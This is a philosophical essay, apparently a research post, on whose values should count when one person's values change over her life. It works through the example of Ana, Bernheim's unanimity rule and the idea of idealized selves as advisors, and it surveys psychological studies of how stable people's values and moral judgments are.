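If we use the wishes Ana actually has at 45, we may find that they conflict. She might want to answer to her boldest self and also to her most loyal self. We can't resolve this just by idealizing her, because she is undecided about how to be idealized. A committee would have the same problem if it couldn't agree on a voting rule and decided to choose one by a vote under the best rule. We also can't assume that Ana already has an implicit plan for working out her values that we would only have to carry out. She might describe one plan on a sunny morning and another after reading a sad novel. If we asked which plan was more typical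 of her, her answer might also depend on her mood.

Her wishes about herself, like the quick-tempered man's wish to be gentle, would also determine which self judges her other desires. That authority needs explaining, because these wishes are desires too. Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). He argued that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could be as indifferent to which of them wins as the wanton addict is to which of his cravings wins. Holton mentions two cases that support Watson's objection. Someone might want to want strawberries only because liking them would be socially useful. A hypnotist could also implant a second-order desire in someone, and obeying it would hardly make that person free. Requiring a third-order desire to approve it wouldn't help,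 because the hypnotist could implant that as well.

Watson would rely instead on a person's values, meaning the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. This gives some attitudes a better claim than others, since valuing something involves judging it worthwhile, while craving it need not. But relying on Ana's cool moments brings back the problem of the calm present.

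The remaining problem with using Ana's actual wishes is that they could never be mistaken, since whichever self she chose to trust would be the right one because she chose it. Yet people do go back on such choices. A man might decide to trust whichever version of himself reasons most consistently. If he then learned that this self would drop his oldest friends because his loyalty to them fits none of his principles, he might well decide that he had trusted the wrong self. Another man might want to trust a self whose faith no fact could shake, and so refuse to learn any that might. Informing him anyway would override his actual wishes, but if we don't, his idealized values may rest on the same ignorance as his present ones.

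If the preferred-self view uses a person's actual wishes, it is also a version of the present-self view. Ana at 45 still decides, and the only difference is that her wishes about which self to trust outrank everything else she wants.

Saying that the man of faith would choose a different self if he knew more makes the definition circular, because it relies on his idealized wishes. We would have to know what he would choose once idealized before we could know how to idealize him.

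If one tried to make use of the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting self endorses, far too many procedures would pass. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him. Whether or not he read it, he would be glad of his choice afterward. He can foresee both reactions and still not know which of the two selves to trust. Brainwashing could pass too, since a skilled brainwasher could give someone almost any values, together with gratitude for the brainwashing.

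In the discussion of *CEV*, one participant suggested a more demanding test for a heroin addict's craving: whether his past self would have wanted it removed, and whether he would also be glad afterwards that it was gone, if very little else about him had changed. Requiring both selves to approve a change is much better than asking only the self it produced. The test would probably rule out most addictions, and it would not allow the novel, because the altruist objects to losing his altruism. But it can't settle Ana's case, because at 25 she would have fought to keep her longing to go abroad, and at 45 she doesn't miss it. We need a starting point because earlier and later selves sometimes disagree like this, and the test gives no verdict when they do.

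### A regress with three Anas

With only three slices, we can trace all of Ana's choices of whom to trust. Let d(s) be the slice whose judgment s would accept once the procedure has informed her. At 45, Ana would defer to herself at 70, whom she expects to be more patient. At 70, she would defer to herself at 45, when she was still closely involved in things. At 25, she trusts neither of her older selves and would defer to her current self. So d(45) = 70, d(70) = 45 and d(25) = 25.

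If a self has authority only because some self grants it, we have to ask each chosen self whom she would choose in turn. That means applying d repeatedly:

| Whom we ask first | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ana at 45 | 70 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| Ana at 70 | 45 | 70 | 45 | 70 |

Ana at 25 prefers to be who she already is, so her answer never changes. The other two each prefer to be the other, so starting with either sends us back and forth forever. The result therefore depends on which Ana we ask first, and choosing that Ana is the same problem we hoped her preferences would solve.

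The alternation does no harm when the two older Anas agree. Both would rather stay near family than take the post abroad, so we can stop at either, though Ana at 25 would still go. But the older two disagree about the boat from the earlier example, which Ana at 45 wants and Ana at 70 doesn't. If we ask Ana at 45 first, the view implies that Ana should buy the boat if we stop after an even number of rounds and keep her money if we stop after an odd number.

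The selection regress also takes this form on the other views. On the whole-life view, some self has to accept a set of weights. On the competent-moment view, some self has to accept a test of competence. In each case, we can ask whether the resulting self or selves would accept the same standard, and whether a different self would have accepted another.

If the number of slices is finite, the chain of deference must either end at a slice who defers to herself or go round in a loop. Different starting slices can lead to different outcomes. When each of three slices can defer to any of the three, there are 27 possible patterns of deference, and all three starts lead to one slice who defers to herself in only nine of them. With n slices, the proportion is 1/n. Letting each self choose therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, though these proportions don't measure how often the problem arises,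 because real people don't choose whom to trust at random.

### Where the regress might stop

One suggestion is to continue until further rounds make no difference, and to treat the stable result as authoritative. Frankfurt answered the regress of higher-order desires in roughly this way. He argued in 1971 that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go further. Peeters reports that Frankfurt later compared it to checking a sum. Someone who keeps getting the same total, and has no reason to expect a different one, can reasonably stop. Still later, he appealed to satisfaction, a state in which a person has no tendency to change her condition.

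The comparison with arithmetic assumes too much, because a subjectivist has no right answer to check values against, as there is for a sum or for the watch in Enoch's objection. Holton also finds that the comparison doesn't fit people in conflict, who have to embrace one desire over another. Stopping at satisfaction is more honest, but people can be satisfied too easily. Ana at 25 is entirely satisfied with her own judgment, and so is the believer whose sect taught him to approve of his conversion.

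Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction fails because it rests on the person's own attitudes to her desires, and proposes an objective analysis instead. An objective test of which desires are Ana's own might well stop the regress, but it would take the choice away from her, and the preferred-self view was attractive mainly because it gave her that choice.

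There may also be more than one stable limit, a possibility Yudkowsky considers for CEV. Programmers have to start with some definition of volition, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and people's extrapolated wishes could then replace it with a better one. Different initial definitions might all lead to essentially the same final one, or to several, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky would accept several, provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. That is sensible for a designer, who has to begin somewhere. But as an account of what makes things valuable, it depends on which self judges whether a place is nice, because Ana's idea of a nice place was different at 25.

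Another possible stopping point is coherence. We would look for the arrangement that best fits all of a person's attitudes together, rather than putting one self or one level of desire in charge. Noggle discusses Rosati's example of Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness and whose dogmatism drives away the friends he longs for. Noggle thinks Randy may have two incompatible core values and may need to give one up. He can decide which by asking how to fit most of his other commitments together, much as sailors repair a ship at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. Watson similarly holds that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of other ends that she keeps.

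This is a believable description of how people change their minds, and it needs no supreme self. But it assumes that consistency is worth the values one gives up for it, which Randy might deny. It also assumes that one arrangement fits best, but he could perhaps build a coherent life around either Rand or his friends. Above all, we need to know whose attitudes to fit together. Ana at 25 and Ana at 45 may each be coherent. To fit the attitudes of all her slices together, we have to decide how much each slice counts, which is the weighting problem of the whole-life view.

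We could also stipulate a number of rounds. If one round is enough, we ask Ana at 45 whom she trusts and start from Ana at 70. If we require two, we start from Ana at 45. The number we choose therefore determines which self we start from. More elaborate stipulations have the same weakness. If we say that what is valuable relative to Ana is whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking about it for a thousand years, one can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

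In practice, we have to accept some limit of this kind, because Ana's employer is waiting for an answer and nobody can simulate her forever. As with the parliament of versions, an arbitrary limit is tolerable in an estimate of what is valuable for her. But it would be very odd if a boat were valuable relative to Ana just because somebody had picked an even number as the limit.

A single round is easier to justify than the others, because Ana at 45 is the one making the decision. If she trusts herself at 70, acting on that trust seems reasonable. But Ana at 70 would then have authority only because Ana at 45 gave it to her, and Ana at 45 could have given it to Ana at 25 instead.

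## The view that no starting moment is privileged

On the view that no starting moment is privileged, it is no more correct for Ana to defer to one of her selves than to another. A cautious form of the view accepts only the conclusions that every starting point leads to. A bolder form lets Ana decide how much weight to give each self.

### What every moment agrees on

Economists usually infer what is better for a person from what she chooses, and they have trouble when she chooses differently at different times. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers someone who picks x over y when the reward is due, but y over x when she chooses beforehand. Some economists trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't set in. One could equally trust the later choice, because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim thinks neither argument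 is clearly better, so he counts both choices as evidence and accepts that it is ambiguous which option is better for her.

The rule he developed with Antonio Rangel ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Let ch(X, d) be whatever she chooses from a menu X under a condition d. Then

x is better than y if and only if, for every menu X that contains both and every condition d, y is not in ch(X, d)

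A condition here is a feature of the choice, such as the date or which option is the default, that may affect what a person picks but isn't part of what she picks. Her hunger when she orders a meal is a condition, but her hunger when she eats it is part of what she gets. Similarly, Ana's change of heart by 70 is a condition, while her bad knees are part of what she gets.

Bernheim's rule concerns the choices people make, or would make, without idealization. To apply it to starting points, we treat each time-slice as a condition and let ch be what that slice would choose after procedure p. If every slice can face every menu and has a consistent ranking, the rule reduces to unanimity, so x is better than y, relative to Ana, if and only if f(s, p) ranks x above y for every slice s.

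Suppose Ana's firm also offers her a transfer to a provincial town where she knows nobody (C).

| Ana's age | Post abroad (A) | Staying near family (B) | Transfer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 45 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

She ranks both A and B above C at all three ages, so each is better than the transfer. A and B remain unranked, because she prefers A at 25 and B at the other two ages.

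This result doesn't depend on a common scale, since we could multiply all her scores at 25 by ten without changing it. It doesn't depend on how we weight the slices either. If every slice prefers A to C, A beats C in a weighted sum whatever the weights, but if even one slice preferred C, we could reverse the result by giving that slice all the weight. So the slices are unanimous on exactly the comparisons where all possible weightings agree.

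Bernheim shows that any rule that ranks more options than this one would sometimes overrule the person by ranking an option she chose below another that was available. For Ana, a rule that ranked B above A would overrule her at 25.

### What a partial ranking can guide

If the post abroad falls through, Ana should stay near her family rather than take the transfer. A friend could tell her this without knowing which of her selves should count. But this ranking doesn't help her choose between the post abroad and staying near her family, which is the choice she wanted help with.

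Two unranked options aren't equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. Suppose the employer offers a larger flat with the post, which makes it slightly more attractive at every age. Ana would still prefer the post at 25 and staying at 45 and 70, so the improved post and staying are unranked too. She could then accept the post with the larger flat, give it up to stay at home, and later take the post with the smaller flat. She never swaps an option for one that ranks below it, but she ends up with a post that is worse at every age than the one she first accepted.

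She could avoid this by changing things only if all her slices approve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a similar test for AI systems that may change what people want. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much someone wants them, and a person whose wants change has several. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as inaction on every one of them. A system that passes can still change its users, as a tutor or a therapist does.

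For Ana, the test's result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If she lives near her family, taking the post fails the test because she would be worse off by her values at 45 and 70. If she is already abroad, coming home fails because she would be worse off by her values at 25. The test rules out moving in both cases, although the scores are the same.

The ranking is more useful for finding new options. Economists ask how much money would compensate someone for a change, and Bernheim shows that there are two answers when the person's choices conflict. Above the higher amount, she always chooses the new situation, and below the lower amount, she always chooses the old one. Between the two amounts, neither situation ranks above the other. Suppose Ana's employer will pay for trips home, and each trip per year adds half a point to the post at 45 and at 70 but nothing at 25. At both later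 ages, six trips would make the post exactly as attractive as staying. With a seventh, she would prefer the post at every age, so if she can negotiate that many, she doesn't need to know which of her selves to trust.

### One slice with a veto

Suppose that at 31 Ana spent eight months in love with a man from the provincial town. She would have given the transfer a 9 and the other options much less, and full information about him wouldn't have changed her mind. The transfer is then no longer worse than A or B, and all three options are unranked. Those eight months would hardly matter in a weighted sum, but here they can prevent a ranking that her values in the other decades all support.

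The problem gets worse as we add slices. If each slice had an independent one-in-twenty chance of preferring the transfer, three slices would all reject it about 86 per cent of the time. With 46 slices, one for each year from 25 to 70, this would fall to about 9 per cent. People don't change at random from year to year, so the real figure would be higher. But if we counted days instead of years, a preference held on a single bad day could prevent unanimity. Bernheim accepts that his ranking may settle very little when choices conflict severely.

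If we required the agreement of most slices instead of all of them, the resulting preferences could form a circle, which can't happen under Bernheim's rule. Suppose Ana ranked three options A, B, C at 25, then B, C, A at 45, and C, A, B at 70. A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two votes to one.

Bernheim would also let us leave out some slices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the facts, as when someone chooses from a partly written description in a dark room. But the procedure p already corrects such mistakes, and Ana at 31 wasn't making one. Letting Ana choose which of her choices should count wouldn't help either, because that brings back the selection regress. Bernheim finds "no logical stopping point" to such choices about choices.

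### Idealized selves as advisors

The writer who argued that neither a person's actual nor idealized wishes can settle how to idealize her is fairly relaxed about gaps in the ranking. He thinks it would be a mistake to devote his life to eating as many bricks as he could, because few, if any, of his possible idealized selves would want to do this, even if they disagree about much else. But he doesn't think he must obey them, even when they all agree. On his view, they are candidate advisors, and he has to decide, as he is now, how far to listen to each.

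He explains this by contrasting passive and active ethics, terms he adapts from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone with a passive approach treats every decision as an attempt to match a standard that already exists. People who believe in objective values often think this way, and an idealizing subjectivist can too, by taking the standard from his idealized self. Suppose Ana's only rule is to do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets that information. Following the rule now means doing what a fully informed Ana would do, but she is that Ana and still hasn't decided. She needs to be able to make a choice that sets a standard instead of following one. He calls this active ethics and thinks it brings subjectivism closer to existentialism.

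The circle is a problem only for some versions of idealization, and he grants that versions based on desire may avoid it. If what matters is what Ana would want, rather than what she would decide or judge to be good, she may find that she wants to stay, just as the ice cream taster can prefer vanilla without first creating a standard. Still, Ana's informed desires could conflict, and more information might not help her decide which to act on.

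He illustrates his own approach with a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. He trusts this ghost a lot, partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He then imagines letting it copy itself, consult anyone who ever lived, experiment with its own mind and build a whole civilization, which reports back on what it values. If that report defined what was valuable for him, he would have to worry whether a slightly different ghost would have led to a different civilization, and why the process should stop where it did. If the ghosts are only advisors, he can learn from them without settling these questions. He would listen closely at first and trust them less as they became harder to understand. Eventually, he would be deciding whether to side with them more than discovering whether they had gone wrong.

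Ana could treat her own selves this way. She might listen to herself at 70 about loneliness and to herself at 25 about regret, without letting either decide about the post. On the preferred-self view, she would look for the self whose judgment settles the matter. On this view, she can take advice from several selves and stop listening to any of them.

### Choosing one ideal self

Another philosopher accepts that each person has many ideal selves but wants a definite answer about what that person should do. His example is Greenie, who cares about her health and relationships and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she could become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist who finds her work absorbing and loves her comrades. These selves all develop from her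 current values but would give her very different advice.

He considers having Greenie follow the ideal self most like her actual self. But several may be equally close to her, and he sees no reason why being more like her should give an ideal self more authority, since each of them is Greenie without her errors. A vote among the ideal selves might give a definite answer, and would probably favour the less extreme careers. His main objection to a vote is that Greenie could almost never work out the result, and might not care about it if she did.

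He proposes that Greenie should follow the recommendations of whichever ideal self she would choose if she could survey them all. The chosen self acts as a trustee, using its own judgment about her interests instead of taking instructions from her. She can choose based on how each self appeals to her, because all of them are already informed and consistent. People do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them.

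This keeps the answer connected to something the person cares about, but the proposal already assumes a starting moment, because all the candidates are idealizations of the person as she is now. He says that an ideal self who was available yesterday may not be available today, because today's candidates start from today's outlook. So Ana at 45 could not choose an ideal self based on her outlook at 25 unless we widened the list to include idealizations of her at every moment of her life.

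Even with a wider list, Ana at 45 would still be the one choosing. He accepts that his solution works only if the actual person would respond to the candidates in a definite way. Ana may respond definitely on any given day, but she could choose a patient trustee on Monday and an adventurous one on Thursday, after the row with her brother. He imagines Greenie looking at the eco-terrorist with a sudden rush of recognition, but that leaves open whether she would feel the same a week later.

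### Whether this returns authority to the present self

On either proposal, Ana makes the decision now, in whatever mood she is in. This looks like the present-self view, or Parfit's present-aim theory, with advisors added. Hearing from many selves won't protect her from a bad mood on Thursday if she then listens only to the selves who agree with her.

A defender can reply that the present self can choose whom to heed without being the standard of correctness. Suppose Ana signs the contract on Thursday, when she briefly prefers the post. On the present-self view, the post is the more valuable option relative to her on Thursday, and if she denies this on Friday, she is wrong. On the advisor view, her decision on Thursday doesn't make the post more valuable, and she is free to decide differently on Friday.

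The distinction is real, but it protects Ana less than it seems to. The contract is signed on either view. And if nothing made Thursday's choice correct, nothing made it incorrect either, so on Friday she can disown it but can't call it a mistake. Philosophers introduced idealization largely to allow for people being wrong about what they want. The advisor view still allows for mistakes about facts and means. For example, a man might take his dog to the park to make it happy, not knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. But the view doesn't allow that Ana could be mistaken about whom to listen to.

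The writer who uses the ghost example calls such choices infallible in a sense. One commenter objected that nobody would call a person's taste in food infallible, and that at some point the word "correct" stops applying. The writer replied that choosing a career doesn't feel like having a taste, because people worry that they are making a terrible mistake. He hasn't worked out how a choice could be non-arbitrary without a standard to follow, so his view doesn't explain this worry.

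Someone who gives up the idea of a privileged self can still care about the outcome. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series arguing against objective moral truths, maintains that things can matter in the ordinary sense without such truths. Similarly, Ana can care a great deal about her brother without believing that some ideal Ana requires her to.

Combining the two forms of the view would limit a mood's effect on Ana's choice. She could first rule out whatever is worse at every age, and then decide for herself among the remaining options. On Thursday she could take the post, but not the transfer. This works only if Thursday isn't one of the slices that must agree. If it is, a sudden liking for the provincial town would keep the transfer available, and she would again have to decide which slices to count.

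### What firm convictions stand to lose

People who doubt that there is one right way to idealize sometimes argue that deferring to a long, open-ended reflection is safe. If different ways of reflecting would lead to the same values, a person who refuses to reflect misses out on those values. If they would lead to different values, no outcome is privileged over the others, so she loses nothing by reflecting.

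Another commenter on the ghost essay objected that this works only for people whose values are still unformed. Someone with firm convictions has something to lose, because reflection could replace a cause she thinks worth fighting for with the somewhat arbitrary result of a process she barely understands. She could reflect more conservatively, leaving her convictions alone and working on the questions she is unsure about. The essay's writer agreed that confidence seems to favour caution, but suggested that uncertain people might have reason to be cautious too.

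The objection is good, because the argument for the safe bet assumes that a person can't prefer her current values if reflection could lead her to different ones. But the firmness of a conviction also depends on when we ask. At 25 Ana was certain she wanted to go abroad, and reflection that might lead her to stay home would have seemed like a threat. At 45 she is less certain of anything, so she has more to gain from reflecting. If firm convictions deserve protection, Ana has a stronger claim to be left as she is at 25 than at 45, but the same reasoning would protect a recruit in his first enthusiastic year in a sect.

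## How much one person's values differ between moments

Ana's scores are invented. If real people's values hardly changed, the choice of starting moment would matter much less. Psychologists have compared the answers people give about their values years, weeks and minutes apart. The results are hard to interpret because a person's answers can change even when their values haven't.

Suppose a woman rates the importance of helping others as 6 in March and 4 in June. She may have come to care less about it, or she may only have come to believe that most help does little good. Or she may have been unsure both times and happened to pick a different number, in which case the difference is noise. Her values differ between the two moments only in the first case.

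Comparing a person's answers across short and long intervals helps separate noise from lasting change. If her answers vary randomly around a fixed average, two answers ten years apart should differ no more, on average, than two answers a week apart. If her values are drifting, the difference should grow with time. Moods complicate this test because a mood might really change what she cares about for an afternoon and then pass, which would look just like noise in the record.

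### Averages, rankings and generations

Many studies report how well people's scores in one survey predict their scores in the next. This measures rank-order stability, or how closely people keep their rank relative to one another. Rank-order stability can be perfect even if everyone's score has changed. In the invented figures below, three people rate how much tradition matters to them, then rate it again twenty years later.

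| | First survey | Second survey, if everyone rises | Second survey, if two people swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The correlation between the surveys is 1 if everyone rises by two points, even though everyone's answer has changed. If Ana and Carla swap answers, the average stays at 3, so a study that reported only averages would not show that two of the three people changed.

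Neither figure is quite what we need, because Ana's decision depends on whether she cares more about new places than about her family, not on whether she cares more about her family than Ben does about his. A few studies come closer by comparing how each person ranks their own values at two times.

Comparing age groups in a single year is even less useful. If 70-year-olds care more about tradition than 25-year-olds do, people may become more traditional as they age, or people born in the 1950s may always have been more traditional. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years to separate the two explanations. They found clear differences between generations, with millennials, for example, valuing hedonism more. Someone who compared only the ages might have concluded that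 people lose interest in pleasure as they get older.

Studies that follow the same people also have a drawback, because participants all live through the same events as they age. A study that ran from 2019 to 2022 would have trouble separating the effects of three years of ageing from those of the pandemic.

### Over years

Much of the research on adults uses ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In one common questionnaire, people read short descriptions of different people, such as someone who looks for adventures, and say how much each person is like them.

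The literature is fairly small. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) was the first systematic review of studies that measured Schwartz's values in the same adults more than once. It covers 19 publications and 25 samples.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 young adults three times, four years apart. The correlation between people's scores on the same value averaged 0.69 across the ten values for the first two surveys, and 0.77 for the last two. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the lower scorer of two people picked at random becomes the higher scorer by the next survey is arccos(r)/π. For 0.69 this is about 26 per cent, so if Ana valued security more than Ben did in the first survey, there was roughly a one in four chance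 that he valued it more than she did four years later.

Some of this measured change is noise. Suppose that two surveys taken on successive days, with no real change between them, would correlate at 0.8. Then surveys four years apart would correlate at only 0.8 even if people's values were completely fixed, and an observed correlation of 0.69 would correspond to an underlying one of 0.69/0.8, or about 0.86. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but any realistic correction makes people look more stable than the raw correlations do.

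The average importance of some values also changed over the eight years. Conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) became more important, as did power and the two values concerned with other people's welfare, benevolence and universalism. Achievement became less important, while openness to change stayed the same. Ana's growing attachment to her family fits this pattern, but her fading interest in living abroad doesn't.

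Vecchione and colleagues also compared how each person ordered the ten values at different times. For three quarters of the respondents, the correlation between the first ordering and the second was above 0.45, and for the following four years it was above 0.61. Some of the remaining quarter may have rearranged their values considerably, but a correlation across only ten values is imprecise, and careless answers would also lower it.

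Not everyone's values keep getting more stable with age, though the higher figures for the second interval might suggest that values settle as people leave their early twenties. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016), a larger study of New Zealanders aged 25 to 75, found that value priorities were highly stable over three years. An exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable around the age of 50 and became less so afterwards.

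Adolescents' values change in more ways. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, who answered questions about their values four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Having power over others and protecting nature became more important to them relative to their other values. Benevolence, excitement, pleasure and keeping up a good public image became less important. The whole-life view gives some weight to the values people held in these years, though few people would want their lives judged by what they valued at 15.

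There is good evidence that some of this variation is not noise. *The Structure of Value Change* (Bardi et al., 2009) examined four longitudinal studies that differed in country, language, interval and questionnaire. In all of them, compatible values tended to move in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. For example, people who came to care more about security typically came to care less about stimulation. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern, which matches Schwartz's circular model of values.

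These changes may have been changes of belief rather than value, because both can produce the same pattern. A man who comes to think the world is more dangerous than he had supposed may rate security higher and adventure lower, even though only his view of the risks has changed. The same ambiguity affects research on major events. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026), a meta-analysis, set out to test whether such events alter the order of a person's values at all, without predicting a direction. Researchers have connected value change with migration, having children, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who loses her savings learns how easily savings disappear, and she may also come to want safety more than anything she learned would justify. Questionnaires measure the combined effect of these two changes without separating them.

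The evidence suggests that people's values do change over years, modestly for most adults and perhaps greatly for a minority. An unknown share of this change is due to changed beliefs. As with moods, even a modest change can reverse a close decision, and it might barely show up in a survey of the person's general values.

### How people see their own change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argued that people underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some recalled what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with those that 40-year-olds remembered, since both groups were describing the decade from 30 to 40. At every age,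 people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. Older people remembered less change, but even those in their fifties and sixties seemed to underestimate how much they would change.

The 40-year-olds may have remembered their earlier selves badly. The researchers checked the personality results against a separate study that had measured the same people twice, and the amounts of change were similar, but they had no such check for values. The 30-year-olds and the 40-year-olds also belonged to different cohorts, so the comparison doesn't follow anyone through the decade.

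Another objection is that people who expect to change, but don't know in which direction, would appear to have the illusion. Suppose Ana rates tradition at 5 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7. If she is asked for her future rating, her best single guess is 5, because it is halfway between 3 and 7. The researchers would record this as a prediction of no change, even though she is sure her rating will change by two points.

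This objection doesn't apply to one of the smaller experiments. The researchers asked some people how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others how much they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago this week. The first group's average answer was $129, and the second group's was $80. Someone who expects her taste to change, in whatever direction, should be wary of paying for a future concert that suits her present taste. However, taste in music is very different from the values in Schwartz's circle, and the payments were hypothetical.

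People are also unreliable about their past selves. In *From Chump to Champ* (2001), Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people tend to describe their earlier selves as inferior to their present ones. In one of their studies, students rated themselves near the start of a term and again about two months later, when they also recalled how they had been at the start. Their ratings hadn't risen, but the students believed they had improved, because they remembered their earlier selves as worse than they had rated them at the time. People were also more critical of an earlier self when the researchers led them to think of that time as distant.

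Wilson and Ross asked mainly about qualities such as social skill and self-confidence, so their results don't show how people judge their former values. If the tendency extends to values, some of the change that Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson's respondents remembered may never have happened, and Ana at 45 might call her old wish to live abroad naive even if she had learned nothing since. These studies are about people's beliefs about their own values and don't measure how much those values change.

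### Over days and weeks

People's moral judgments, at least, often change within a week, which we wouldn't expect if values drifted slowly over years. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save several people by causing one person's death, for instance by pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely should) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (definitely should not).

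The ratings from the two weeks correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of the individual ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched from thinking the act should be done to thinking it should not, or the reverse. The proportion of these reversals ranged from 8 per cent for a surgeon killing a patient for his organs to 20 per cent for diverting poisonous gas towards one worker. They averaged 3.56 points, much more than a move from slightly in favour to slightly against. But 46 per cent of the participants reversed none of their six judgments.

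Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about dilemmas of this kind with answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements, and found that all three were about equally stable. He had expected the judgments about dilemmas to be less stable, since the dilemmas are meant to be hard.

Changing one's mind for a good reason would be harmless. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a considered change should last, so they invited the same people back for a third week to check. But people who had reversed a judgment between the first two weeks were more likely than others to reverse it again, with odds about five times as high. About 16 per cent of the 241 people who took part in the third week said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19 per cent of the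 reversals between the first two weeks. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their judgments.

The test of persistence is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the people who changed once were the ones likely to change again, not how many of them kept their new view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also warn that people often don't know why they changed their minds. Still, all three kinds of evidence agree, and together they make it unlikely that most of the reversals were reasoned.

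The size of the weekly changes also suggests that few of them were lasting changes of value. If the correlation kept falling each week to 0.66 of its previous level, as it did in the first week, it would be about 0.19 after four weeks (0.66⁴), and people's moral views would be almost unrecognisable within a month. But *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports that people's hypothetical trolley choices still helped to predict what they did four to five years later, when other participants' earnings were at stake. The prediction was statistically significant, but not necessarily strong. Vecchione and colleagues also found correlations after four years that were about as high as those for the dilemmas after a week. They combined several answers for each value, which averages out some noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the obvious explanation is that people have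 fairly lasting views and report them inconsistently.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), who are interested in training AI systems on people's moral judgments, studied the same problem with more realistic cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

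When nearly everybody agreed about a case, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. In the cases that really divided people, an average of between 10 and 14 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

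These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often two answers to the same question differed. If someone departs from her usual answer with probability q each time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is about 23 per cent when q = 0.13. So people may have been even less consistent about disputed kidney cases than about the dilemmas, although the figure would be lower if a few very inconsistent people accounted for most of the departures.

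Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to calculate how close each case was for that person. People's answers were less stable in closer cases, with a correlation of 0.43 between margin and stability. Inattention doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients can choose differently on Monday and Thursday without any change in what she cares about.

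In another analysis, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each session of a person's answers and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible cases, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. The true gap is probably wider than seven points. One session of data is not enough to recover even a fixed rule, so models fitted to an imaginary person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 per cent of cases. The models of different people also had an advantage, because they were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

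A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found signs of change as well as noise. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of kidney cases over up to two weeks. Answers to repeated cases changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). For the 153 least consistent people, a model trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed. If their answers had only varied randomly around fixed values, the model's error rate should have stayed the same.

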